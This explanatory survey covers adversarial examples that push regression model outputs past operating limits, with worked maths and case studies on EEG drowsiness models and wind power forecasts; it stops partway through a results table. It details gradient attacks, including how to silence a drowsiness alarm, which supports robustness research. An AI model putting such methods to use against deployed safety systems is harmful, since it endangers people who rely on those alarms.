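# Bounded Adversarial Examples That Push Regression Models Past Operating Limits

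## What it means to push a prediction past a limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model returns a wrong output. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. For example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a cat can make a classifier label it "dog". A regression model instead returns a number, such as a temperature, a steering angle, a plant's power output or a flight's arrival time. Engineers often set an operating limit for that number, and crossing it triggers an action such as sounding an alarm or shutting down a machine. A small change to the input can then do harm by moving the output across the limit, even if the new output looks plausible.

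Let x be the list of input values and f the model. The clean prediction f(x) is the model's output on the unchanged input, and c is the operating limit. A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each input value, and the model's output on the changed input is f(x + δ). The budget ε is the maximum size of δ. The examples throughout use an upper limit; a lower limit only reverses the signs.

### Choosing what counts as success

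An attack on a classifier can be judged by whether the predicted class changes. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, observed that regression has "no natural margin" of this kind. Almost any change to the input moves the output a little, so the attacker, or the engineer testing the model, has to decide how much movement matters. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, noted that this also affects defence. The provable defences of the time assumed that a classifier's answer should not change at all under a small perturbation, but a regression model that met this standard everywhere would be a constant and therefore useless. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, still found no formal definition of an attack on a regression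 model, so they used the perturbation within the budget that causes the largest error.

Researchers have measured changes in a regression model's predictions in several ways. In *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021) report the error against the true value and the "fooling error", which is the distance between the new output and the model's own clean prediction. They mention work on driving models by Deng and colleagues (2020), who set a threshold on the deviation from the original prediction. These measures all depend on the distance from a reference value, whereas an operating limit is a single point on the output scale, so a shift of 2 units across it can matter more than a shift of 20 units elsewhere.

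*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models for tabular data, suggests that this research has paid little attention to regression because there are few regression datasets, adversarial threats to regression are less common, and classification is simpler. The rarity of attacks is a weak reason to neglect the subject, since regression accounts for a large share of safety-critical applications, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

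### Two ways to pose the problem

With the budget fixed in advance, the attacker looks for the highest output within reach:

maximise f(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

With the limit fixed instead, the attacker looks for the smallest change that reaches it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≥ c

A fixed budget keeps the change small but may leave the output short of the limit. The smallest change that reaches the limit, if one exists, may be so large that an operator would notice it. Balda and colleagues draw the same contrast for classifiers. The two problems are closely linked because the size of the smallest change is also the smallest budget at which the maximum output reaches the limit c.

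The bars ‖ ‖ stand for a norm, a measure of the size of δ. L∞ is the largest single change in δ. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of inputs changed, which is not strictly a norm, though it is usually treated as one. L∞ suits cases where every reading has its own tolerance, and L0 suits an attacker who can alter only one or two readings. The regression tests in *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) use L2 because it allows the same strength in every direction.

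### The linear case

Suppose that the model is linear. Each input i then has a constant sensitivity gᵢ, the amount by which the output rises when that input rises by one unit, and

f(x + δ) = f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The distance to the limit is c − f(x), and the perturbation has to make the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ at least that large.

Under L∞, every input may move by up to ε. The output rises most when each input moves by the full ε, upwards where its sensitivity is positive and downwards where it is negative. This raises the output by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

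An L2 bound limits the length of the whole perturbation vector to ε, so the output rises most when each input changes in proportion to its sensitivity gᵢ. The output then rises by ε√(g₁² + … + gₙ²).

An L0 limit restricts only the number of inputs changed, k, so changing one sensitive input could still move the output any distance. It therefore also needs a cap, a, on the size of each change. The best attack picks the k inputs with the largest absolute sensitivities and moves each by a in the direction that raises the output. The output rises by a times the sum of those k absolute sensitivities.

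The smallest change is the distance to the limit divided by the number that multiplies ε, or a. In an example with sensitivities of 30, −20 and 10 to three scaled inputs, the clean prediction is 92 and the limit is 100, so the distance is 8.

| Measure | Rise in the output | Size needed to cross | Changes to the three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 60ε | 0.133 | +0.133, −0.133, +0.133 |
| L2 | 37.4ε | 0.214 | +0.171, −0.114, +0.057 |
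| L0, one input | 30a | 0.267 | +0.267, 0, 0 |

Each row gives the smallest perturbation only by its own measure, so the column of sizes is not a ranking. The L∞ perturbation, for example, has a Euclidean length of 0.231, more than the L2 solution's 0.214. With a cap of a = 0.2, changing the first input alone raises the prediction only to 98, so the attacker must also change the second, which brings it to 102.

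The L∞ row also shows why models with many inputs can be fragile. A model with 300 inputs, each with a sensitivity of only 0.2, has the same total of 60 and crosses the limit at the same budget of 0.133. A single input would have to move by 40 to cross the limit alone, which is implausible. Random noise would not cross it either, because if each of the 300 inputs moves up or down by 0.133 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.5.

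Balda and colleagues prove the general rule for any Lp norm with p greater than 1. To a first approximation, a perturbation cannot succeed if its Lp norm is smaller than the margin divided by the q-norm of the gradient, where q = p/(p − 1). Their margin is the gap between two class scores. Replacing that gap with c − f(x) gives the L∞ and L2 figures in the table.

### From a straight line to a neural network

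A neural network is not linear, but close to any given input it usually behaves almost as if it were. The Jacobian is the matrix of its output sensitivities at that input, with a row for each output and a column for each input. A model with a single output has a Jacobian of one row, which is the list g₁ … gₙ again. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, write it out as a product of the network's layers:

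J = D_L W_L … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

Here W contains the weights of a layer and D contains the slopes of its activation functions, the curves that each unit applies to its input. The slopes depend on x, so the Jacobian J changes from one input to the next. Ordinary backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can calculate J with little computation. The linear solution then applies with J in place of the constant sensitivities.

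The first-order estimate holds only near the original input. Suppose that in the example above the sensitivity to the first input drops from 30 to 15 halfway through the change. That input then adds 3 units instead of 4, and the prediction reaches only 99. The attacker has to run the model on the altered input to discover this. The usual remedy is to take several smaller steps and recompute the Jacobian after each. Balda and colleagues also note that the first-order estimate fails entirely along some directions, where the Jacobian gives no change and only the curvature of the function moves the output.

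The best-known use of the linear solution is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for image classifiers. It takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the training loss:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

This is the L∞ solution with the loss in place of the output. The usual loss in regression is the squared error (f(x) − y)², where y is the true value. Its gradient is 2(f(x) − y) times the sensitivities, so the sign of the existing error determines whether the attack raises or lowers the prediction. If the prediction is 92 and the true value is 90, a budget of 0.1 raises the prediction to 98, but if the true value is 94, the same method lowers it to 86, away from the limit. If the prediction is exactly right, the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the attack. Balda and colleagues avoid this by starting from a randomly shifted point.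 An attacker aiming at an upper limit can use the gradient of f instead. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025), which applies the gradient sign method to a linear model of 5G network data, makes the related observation that the choice of signs controls the direction of the error.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller gradient steps and returns the input to the allowed set after each one.

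Several outputs make the problem harder in ways that don't arise with a single output and a single limit. For L2, Balda and colleagues still obtain an exact answer to the linearised problem, the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. For L∞, they show that the linearised problem is NP-hard, meaning that no one knows an efficient way to solve every instance, so they use a greedy approximation that sets the sign of the perturbation one input at a time.

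### What the attacker knows

All of these calculations assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely and can compute its Jacobian. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, describes the standard method for a black-box attacker, who has no access to the model's internals. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks it with white-box methods and relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to work on another. An attacker who lacks data can query the target model and add its predictions to the training set.

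That account concerns classifiers, but a regression model may be easier to probe because every query returns a number and not just a label. An attacker who changes one input at a time by a small amount can estimate all the sensitivities of a model with n inputs from n + 1 queries, or four for the three-input example. The precision of the returned number limits the accuracy of the estimate, and a model with thousands of inputs needs thousands of queries for a single Jacobian. An attacker can also use a generator network, a second neural network that learns to output the perturbation in one pass.

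### Units, ranges and clipping

Modellers usually scale their inputs before training, often by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A change of 0.133 in an input scaled this way is 0.133 standard deviations, and multiplying by the input's standard deviation converts it to physical units. Suppose the three inputs are temperature, flow and pressure, with standard deviations of 15 °C, 6 kg/s and 0.3 bar. The L∞ solution then raises the temperature by 2 °C, lowers the flow by 0.8 kg/s and raises the pressure by 0.04 bar. The single-input solution raises the temperature by 4 °C.

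The scaling convention matters as much as the budget. Some modellers divide changes to an input by its standard deviation, and others by its full range. If the thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 15 °C and a range of 100 °C, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 1.5 °C under the first convention and 10 °C under the second. Gupta and colleagues include the scaling in the definition of the budget by weighting the perturbation by the covariance matrix of the inputs before measuring it. In the simplest case, this means dividing each change by that input's standard deviation.

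After each step, the attacker clips the altered input by resetting any value that has left the interval from x − ε to x + ε or the input's own valid range. Clipping to the valid range can considerably increase the perturbation needed to cross the limit. Suppose the temperature in the example is already 0.05 scaled units below the top of its range. After clipping, the L∞ perturbation of 0.133 adds 1.5 units through the temperature and 4 through the other two inputs, so the prediction reaches only 97.5. To cross the limit, the attacker must solve the problem again with the range included, which gives a required change of 0.217 in both the flow and the pressure.

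Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about attacks that may change only some of the inputs. Solving for changes to all the inputs and then setting some of those changes to zero gives a weaker attack than solving for changes to only the permitted inputs from the start.

An example can be unrealistic even when every input is within its valid range. A temperature and a pressure, for instance, can each be in range but physically impossible together. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), which deals with classifiers of tabular data, lists further restrictions from earlier work: the type of each input, whether it can change, and the relations between inputs. Its review of the field found only one earlier attack that respected such relations.

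### Distance to the limit and success rates

For a fixed limit, whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the clean prediction. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attack on the earlier linear model raises every prediction by exactly 6. If the clean predictions in a test set are spread evenly from 80 to 100, all those above 94 cross the limit, and the success rate is 30%. If they are spread evenly from 60 to 80, the success rate is zero.

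If success is instead defined as a fixed shift, both test sets give a rate of 100% when the prediction must rise by at least 5 and zero when it must rise by at least 7. A published rate for a fixed limit cannot be compared with one for a fixed shift, and two rates for the same fixed limit can be compared only if the clean predictions were at similar distances from it. Successes on inputs whose predictions start just below the limit are also somewhat suspect, because random noise would push many of them over it. Careful evaluators exclude cases that were already over the limit, report how far the rest were from it, and test random perturbations of the same size alongside the attack.

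### A false reading and a real change

The same change in a model's inputs can have two different causes. Someone may falsify a reading, so that the thermometer shows 352 °C while the vessel stays at 350 °C. The true state has not changed, so neither has the true output, and the entire change in the prediction is error. Or the vessel may really warm by 2 °C. The true output may then change too, and a prediction above the limit may be correct.

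Suppose the true output in the example is 92, equal to the clean prediction, and the L∞ perturbation raises the prediction to 100. If the perturbation only falsified a reading, the true output is still 92 and all 8 units are error. If the physical state really changed and the system responds exactly as the model does, the true output is also 100, so there is no error and the alarm is correct. If the state changed but the system responds half as strongly, the true output is 96 and the error is 4.

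For simplicity, Nguyen and Raff treat a perturbed input as a false reading. They assume that the perturbation leaves the true value unchanged, but concede in a footnote that this is not strictly true. Their defence, however, allows for the true value to change. Ideally, they argue, training should penalise a model only when its prediction changes more than the true function would. Since the true function is unknown, they estimate the permitted change from the difference between the true values of a training example and its nearest neighbour.

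### The early experiments

Before 2018, most work on adversarial regression covered special cases, such as linear models or particular detection systems. Balda and colleagues tested networks whose output is a whole image. Two were autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, and one added colour to grey photographs. The autoencoder for handwritten digits removed random noise but failed on adversarial perturbations. The one for small colour photographs withstood changes to a single pixel but deteriorated when the attack altered 100 pixels, just under a tenth of the image. The colouring network was the most fragile. An attack that took repeated small steps lowered its output quality by over 10 decibels more than a one-step attack did, which means more than ten times the mean squared error. The averages rest on only 20 images per dataset, so the direction of these results is more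 reliable than their size.

Nguyen and Raff studied networks that output a single number. They took five public datasets with six target values, trained a small network with one hidden layer on each, and attacked it with full knowledge of the model. They used two attacks, each with an L∞ budget of 0.1 on normalised inputs. One of them, PGD, took ten steps of 0.025. The mean squared errors of the undefended networks, averaged over six training runs, were as follows.

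| Target | No attack | Gradient sign | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 2,010 |
| Position of a CT image in the body | 94.1 | 516 | 522 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 | 0.278 | 0.322 |
| Compressor decay in a ship's gas turbine | 0.000338 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 |
| Turbine decay in the same ship | 0.000139 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 |

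For house prices, the typical error rises from about $3,800 to about $7,000. The errors for the two ship targets grow roughly 50-fold and 95-fold, while the error for murders barely changes because that network was already poor before the attack. Nine extra attack steps add almost no error, except on the malware score. This is expected if these small networks are nearly linear across the perturbation budget.

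The comparison is fair because both attacks have the same budget. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, set the budget at 0.1 for the gradient sign method and 0.3 for PGD on their four tabular datasets, so the larger errors they record under PGD are little evidence of which method is stronger.

Nguyen and Raff's defence roughly halved the error on house prices under PGD, from 48.9 to 25.0, with almost no increase in error on clean data. On the CT images, it reduced the error under attack from 522 to 321 but raised the clean error from 94 to 145. The defence offers no guarantee for any particular input. That would require a certified bound, which is a proven limit on how far the output can move.

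Gupta and colleagues, at the electronics company Thales and Université Paris-Saclay, came closest to an industrial setting. They used flight records with more than 2.2 million training examples, as well as three public datasets (the output of a power plant, the quality of red wine and the age of abalone). The flight model refines an estimate of arrival time from 14 inputs, including speed, distance, departure delay and the initial estimate. Their method solves the linearised problem exactly for several norms. Because reversing a perturbation's sign gives an equally good solution in that approximation, the method then runs the network on the few candidates and keeps the one with the largest error.

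On the flight data, an attack with an L2 budget of 0.1 raised the mean error from 0.0092 to 0.0209, while random noise of the same length raised it to only 0.0096. An L∞ budget of 0.1 raised it to 0.0311, but that budget is looser because it lets every input move by 0.1 at once, so the higher error does not show that L∞ is the better attack. Leaving the four categorical inputs (such as airline and aircraft type) unchanged made hardly any difference.

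Doubling the L2 budget from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubled the fooling error on the flight data, from 0.0118 to 0.0240, and exactly doubled it on the power plant data, from 0.0040 to 0.0080. On the wine data the error a little less than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.21. For budgets of this size, the straight-line calculation is a fair guide to how far an average prediction will move. Like Balda and colleagues and Nguyen and Raff before them, Gupta and colleagues measured average errors and set no limit on the output, so their results don't show how many predictions would have crossed an operating limit.

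## Brain-signal regression: the smallest change that crosses a threshold

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Some brain–computer interfaces, which let a computer respond to such signals, use regression models to estimate a person's state, such as how drowsy a driver is. Meng, Lin and colleagues attacked two such models in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019). They set a target for each prediction and looked for the smallest perturbation that would reach it. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), credits them with the first attack of this type on a regression-based brain–computer interface.

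A drowsiness monitor might tell a driver to take a break when its estimate is high. Meng and colleagues describe the danger that an attack could lower the estimate and leave a tired driver without a warning. Their experiments, however, only raised the estimates.

### The two prediction tasks

The driving data come from a simulator experiment with 16 people, of whom 15 had usable recordings, with about 1,000 samples each. Wu, Lawhern and colleagues (2017), in *Driver Drowsiness Estimation from EEG Signals Using Online Weighted Adaptation Regularization*, describe the set-up. Participants drove along an empty virtual highway at 100 km/h, and every 5 to 10 seconds the car drifted out of its lane. The time τ that the driver took to respond, in seconds, gives a drowsiness index between 0 and 1:

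y = max{0, (1 − e^−(τ−1)) / (1 + e^−(τ−1))}

A response within one second gives an index of 0, two seconds gives 0.46 and four seconds gives 0.91.

In the second task, 17 people tapped a phone screen as soon as a circle appeared, and the model predicts their reaction times from their EEG. In *EEG-Based User Reaction Time Estimation Using Riemannian Geometry Features*, Wu, Lance and colleagues (2017) exclude one person because of suspected recording errors and report average times between 0.42 and 1.03 seconds for the other 16.

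Meng and colleagues attacked a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. The inputs to both are the average signal power at each electrode in the theta (4–7 Hz) and alpha (7–13 Hz) frequency bands. They trained some models on 90% of one person's data and tested them on the rest. They trained others on data from everyone except one person and tested them on that person's data.

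### The goal, and a substitution in it

Meng and colleagues write g for the model and x′ for the altered input, and state their goal as:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to g(x′) ≥ y + t

Here y is the true value and t is a chosen increase. An attacker would rarely know y when the model makes its prediction. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), which studies attacks on electricity price forecasts, notes that the true value is unknown in regression tasks. Meng and colleagues replace y with the clean prediction g(x) in both their algorithms and their measure of success, so the actual target is g(x) + t.

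The two targets can differ a lot. Suppose the true drowsiness index is 0.6, the clean prediction is 0.4 and t is 0.2. The stated goal requires a prediction of 0.8, but the algorithm stops at 0.6 and counts the attack as a success, even though the prediction now matches the true index.

### CW-R, step by step

Their main method, CW-R, adapts an attack on image classifiers that Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1, and it has to keep the altered inputs in that range. Clipping them can stall the search, because the gradient is zero for any value that has overshot the range. CW-R instead searches over a new variable ω, with

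x′ = ½(tanh(ω) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ stays between 0 and 1 for any ω. An input of 0.5 corresponds to ω = 0, and adding 0.5 to ω moves the input to 0.73. An input of 0.9 corresponds to ω = 1.10, and the same step moves it only to 0.96.

The method then replaces the condition on the output with a penalty, and minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂ + w · max{g(x) + t − g(x′), 0}

The penalty shrinks as the prediction rises and vanishes once it reaches the target. From then on only the distance term has a gradient, and it pulls x′ back towards the original input. The search therefore settles close to the target. (The weight w appears as c in the paper, where it has nothing to do with an operating limit.)

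In the linear example with sensitivities of 30, −20 and 10, the prediction has to rise by 8, and a perturbation of length r in the best direction raises it by 37.4r. The quantity to minimise is r + w · max{8 − 37.4r, 0}, where w is the weight on the remaining shortfall. If w is below 1/37.4, or about 0.027, any perturbation increases this quantity, so the best choice is to change nothing. For any larger w, the minimum is in theory at r = 0.214, which puts the prediction exactly on the limit. In practice, a very large w makes gradient descent jump back and forth across the limit.

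CW-R searches for the weight w by binary search. After each run of gradient descent, it lowers w if the prediction reached the target and raises w if it didn't. It keeps the shortest successful perturbation from all the runs. On image classifiers, Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest weight that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

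Meng and colleagues search more coarsely. They start with a weight of 0.01, allow weights up to 10,000 and make nine runs. If the first weight fails, halving from 10,000 over the remaining eight runs cannot bring the weight below about 39.

The paper also has two errors that affect reimplementation. One formula adds ½(tanh(ω) + 1) to x instead of replacing x with it, so inputs could only increase. The pseudocode picks the next weight before updating the search bounds, so the result of one run sets a bound at a weight that has not yet been tried. The starting point is also worth checking, since CW-R starts from a random ω, whereas the version of the original attack in the software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) starts from the unchanged input.

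### The iterative gradient version

The second method, IFGSM-R, applies projected gradient descent to the penalty from CW-R. Each of its 25 steps moves every input by 0.001, and Meng and colleagues try 30 L∞ budgets, from 0.001 to 0.030. Once the prediction reaches the target, the penalty's gradient is zero, so the input stops moving.

Nothing in this method moves the input back toward the original. The last step can push the prediction well past the target, and input values that barely affect the output change as much as the influential ones. But the method doesn't have to search over a weight, and it needs far less computation than CW-R. Meng and colleagues describe the amount of computation CW-R needs as "much higher" but give no running times.

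### Results

They tested a single value of t, 0.2. These are the results for the neural network:

| Task and test person | Method | Success rate | L2 size | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, person in the training data | CW-R | 99.94% | 0.59 | 0.200 |
| | IFGSM-R | 99.54% | 1.73 | 0.245 |
| Driving, new person | CW-R | 100% | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| | IFGSM-R | 99.97% | 1.34 | 0.260 |
| Reaction time, person in the training data | CW-R | 100% | 3.70 | 0.200 |
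| | IFGSM-R | 99.19% | 7.84 | 0.220 |
| Reaction time, new person | CW-R | 99.91% | 0.53 | 0.200 |
| | IFGSM-R | 99.56% | 2.31 | 0.255 |

Success rates against ridge regression were similar. Meng and colleagues say that CW-R always had the higher rate, but in one case, against ridge regression on the reaction times of new people, IFGSM-R reached 99.94% and CW-R 99.81%.

The perturbations from IFGSM-R are two to four times as long as those from CW-R, measured in L2. Part of that gap arises because CW-R minimises L2, while IFGSM-R works within an L∞ budget.

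The attack must have changed the EEG recordings rather than the band powers that the model computes from them. The reaction-time task has about 124 band powers, and changing each by at most 0.03 would give a perturbation with an L2 size of no more than 0.33, but the reported sizes run to 7.84. In the version of the data that Wu, Lance and colleagues used, a trial has 62 channels of 1,250 readings, or 77,500 values. Spread over that many values, a perturbation of 3.70 is a typical change of about 1.3% of the input range, and one of 0.53 is about 0.2%. The models tested on new people seem much easier to attack in this task, but Meng and colleagues don't explain how they scaled the recordings, and a different scaling for pooled data could account for some of the difference.

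The control experiment added random noise about as large as the larger of the two attacks' perturbations. The noise never produced the required rise. It also left the average output and average error unchanged to four decimal places in all eight comparisons. That is surprisingly exact for noise of this size and is worth checking in a replication.

The altered signals look the same as the originals in the published plots. Most of the perturbation's energy lies between 3 and 10 Hz, largely within the bands the models use. Meng and colleagues conclude that a computer would also struggle to detect the change, but they did not test a detector.

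A rise of 0.2 is about as large as the network's ordinary error, which was between 0.14 and 0.24 on clean data. An operator looking at a single prediction could therefore hardly tell such an attack from a bad estimate. Six other drowsiness models listed in *CBraMod* (2024) are no more precise, with typical errors of 0.28 to 0.29 on SEED-VIG, a public dataset that also scores drowsiness from 0 to 1, based on eye closure.

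The evidence that perturbations transfer between models is weaker. Using the reaction-time models trained and tested on the same person, Meng and colleagues applied perturbations made for the network to the ridge regression, and the reverse. The average output still rose clearly, though less than in the model the perturbations were made for. They show this only in a plot of average outputs, so the share of predictions that reached the target is unknown. The test was also an easy one, because the two models shared the same features and learned from the same person's data. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) studies a harder case, in which the attacker has a public EEG encoder but cannot query the private model built on it.

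### From a moving target to a fixed limit

The target g(x) + t moves with every input, but an alarm goes off at a fixed value. *DrowzEE-G-Mamba* (2024), for example, separates "awake" from "drowsy" on SEED-VIG at an eye-closure score of 0.5. CW-R needs only a small change to aim at a fixed limit c. The penalty becomes

max{c − g(x′), 0}

and an attack succeeds when g(x′) ≥ c. The tanh variable and the search over w stay the same, and inputs whose clean predictions are already at or above c drop out of the test.

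The table compares the two targets for four clean predictions and a limit of 0.5. It assumes the perturbation grows in proportion to the rise, at the average rate for the driving network on new people (a perturbation of 0.40 for a rise of 0.2).

| Clean prediction | Size for a rise of 0.2 | Prediction after that rise | Size to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
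| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | already over |

With the moving target, all four cases count as successes, although the first prediction is still far below the alarm and the last was above it from the start. The near-perfect success rates that Meng and colleagues report therefore don't apply to a fixed limit.

Because the target moves with the prediction, it can also exceed the top of the scale. Wu, Lawhern and colleagues report that each of the 15 drivers had some drowsiness indices at or close to 1. Raising a prediction of 0.9 by 0.2 gives 1.1, which a simple range check would catch. The same 0.2 increase also represents a larger slowdown higher on the scale. An increase from 0.1 to 0.3 means a response 0.4 seconds slower, while an increase from 0.7 to 0.9 means a response 1.2 seconds slower.

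To silence an alarm, the attacker has to bring the prediction below c, so the penalty becomes max{g(x′) − c, 0}. The drowsiest drivers are now the hardest cases. With a limit of 0.5, a prediction of 0.55 has to fall by just over 0.05, but one of 0.95 has to fall by more than 0.45. An average over all drivers would therefore overstate the risk to the sleepiest ones, for whom a missed alarm is most dangerous. The same driver can also move between easy and hard cases during a drive. In the SEED-VIG test data, *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) attributes 90.2% of the variation in drowsiness to changes within a session and 9.8% to differences between sessions.

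CW-R has no budget, so with a fixed limit it could reach a high success rate by making large changes in the hard cases. The size of each change therefore matters more than the success rate. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) recommends plotting the share of inputs that withstand the attack at every budget, and does this for image classifiers. For a drowsiness model, the curve would show the share of predictions still on the right side of the limit. In the table above, one of the three eligible cases crosses the limit at a budget of 0.1, two at 0.4 and all three at 0.8.

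### Where the result stands in 2026

An attack can show that a perturbation of a certain size is enough, but not that a smaller one would fail, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, as Scionis and colleagues point out. The sizes from CW-R are such bounds, and newer methods might lower them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on image classifiers and found that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD performed best. Results also depended on the software library, with APGD scoring 90.9% of the best possible result in one library and 26% in another on the same image dataset.

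No attack on an EEG regression model, or defence of one, seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Recent work on EEG robustness concerns classifiers and detectors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested six large pretrained EEG models on ten datasets, with tasks such as sleep staging and seizure detection. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) compared small convolutional networks under gradient attacks. Drowsiness regression is still an active benchmark, but *NeurDuo-EEG* scores it by correlation and explained variance, which do not measure resistance to attack.

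The most promising defence for these signals combines adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs, with aligning the recordings of different people. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) reports that the combination improves both accuracy and robustness. All the applications of alignment it reviews are classification problems, and it lists drowsiness and reaction time among the regression problems still to be tried. Outside EEG, *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) trains regression models on wine and property data against a simulated adversary that alters some of the inputs. The number of examples the adversary can alter needs careful tuning, because too few hardly affect the training and too many make the model overestimate the threat.

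## Wind power forecasts: the largest shift within a fixed budget

Grid operators and energy traders plan around forecasts of how much power wind turbines will produce over the next few hours. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) tests how far an attacker can shift these forecasts by slightly changing the input wind speeds. The size of the change is fixed, and the attacker looks for the largest effect, whereas the attack on brain signals fixed the rise in the output and searched for the smallest change that would produce it.

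### Two models and one budget

The study covers two forecasting tasks. For single wind farms, Heinrich and colleagues trained one long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time, for each of ten Australian farms. Each LSTM predicts its farm's power over the next eight hours from the power measured there over the past 12 hours and a wind speed forecast for each of the eight hours ahead.

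The model for the whole of Germany is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network designed for images. It forecasts the power in a given hour from five maps of wind speed, one for that hour and one for each of the four hours before it. Each map is a grid of 100 by 85 cells, so each forecast depends on 42,500 numbers. Both models express power as a share of installed capacity, from 0 to 1.

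The attacker may change only the wind speeds, each by no more than 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 m/s. Heinrich and colleagues based this L∞ budget on the power curve of a common turbine, the Enercon E-115. Even where the curve is steepest, a change of 0.5 m/s alters the turbine's output by no more than 10% of its rated power. If a forecast shifts by more than that, the model is too sensitive, even if the wind really did change.

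### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The untargeted version of the attack repeats one update:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip{ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) }

The attack starts from the unchanged input. At each step it runs the model, computes the loss L (for example, the mean squared error over the eight hours), and uses backpropagation to find the gradient of L with respect to every wind speed. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient, so every wind speed moves up or down by the same amount, α. In the wind study, α is 0.003 standard deviations, about 0.01 m/s.

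The clip then projects the result back onto the L∞ ball, the set of inputs that differ from the original by at most ε in every value. If a scaled wind speed starts at 0.400, it has to stay between 0.250 and 0.550, so a step to 0.552 becomes 0.550. The L∞ projection treats each value separately, whereas an L2 projection would shrink the whole perturbation vector.

The attack takes 100 steps, which could total 0.30, twice the budget. A wind speed can therefore reach the edge of its interval in 50 steps and still return to its starting value if the gradient reverses. Heinrich and colleagues chose enough steps that doubling the number would not make the attack more successful. The one-step gradient method uses the whole budget at once and cannot adjust the change afterward.

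A second clip, to the valid range, must keep wind speeds from falling below zero. Scaling turns a wind speed of zero into a negative number, and that number is the clip's lower limit. Heinrich and colleagues mention this clip only for their random-noise attack. The attacks on electricity price forecasts in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* set negative values for solar power, wind power and demand to zero.

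### Three goals from three losses

An untargeted attack maximises the error against the true value y. As with the one-step method, the sign of the existing error usually determines whether the forecast moves up or down, so the attacker cannot choose the direction.

A targeted attack tries to make the forecast follow a chosen curve. It replaces y with that curve and subtracts the gradient step instead of adding it, so the forecast moves closer to the curve. Heinrich and colleagues used rising, falling, constant and zigzag curves. The zigzag is unrealistic and tests how freely an attacker could shape the forecast.

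What they call a semi-targeted attack increases the error while steering the forecast into a band between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. Its loss is

L(f(x), y) − 1000 · L₍ₐ,ᵦ₎(f(x))

where the second term measures how far the forecast lies outside the band. Suppose the band runs from 0.75 to 1, the forecast is 0.40 and the true value is 0.45. The error term alone would push the forecast down, away from the truth, but the penalty is far stronger and pushes it up. Inside the band the penalty vanishes, and the attack goes on increasing the error until the forecast reaches an edge.

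Pushing the forecast into a target band corresponds to crossing an operating limit. For an upper limit c, the band runs from c to 1, and for a lower limit it runs from 0 to c. The study's "very high" band, from 0.75 to 1, corresponds to an upper limit of 0.75, and its "low" band, from 0 to 0.25, to a lower limit of 0.25. The other two bands have limits on both sides. The band applies to all eight hours, but a single hour past the limit may be enough to trigger an alarm. To trigger such an alarm, an attacker can maximise the forecast for one hour and ignore the rest.

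An untargeted attack may push the forecast past either limit or neither. A targeted attack pushes it past a limit if the chosen curve crosses that limit and the forecast follows the curve closely enough, but it also uses part of the perturbation budget to match the curve where it doesn't cross a limit.

### How far the forecasts moved

The table gives the root mean square error as a percentage of installed capacity. The PGD column is for the untargeted attack.

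| Model | Training | No attack | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single farms (LSTM) | ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| | adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |
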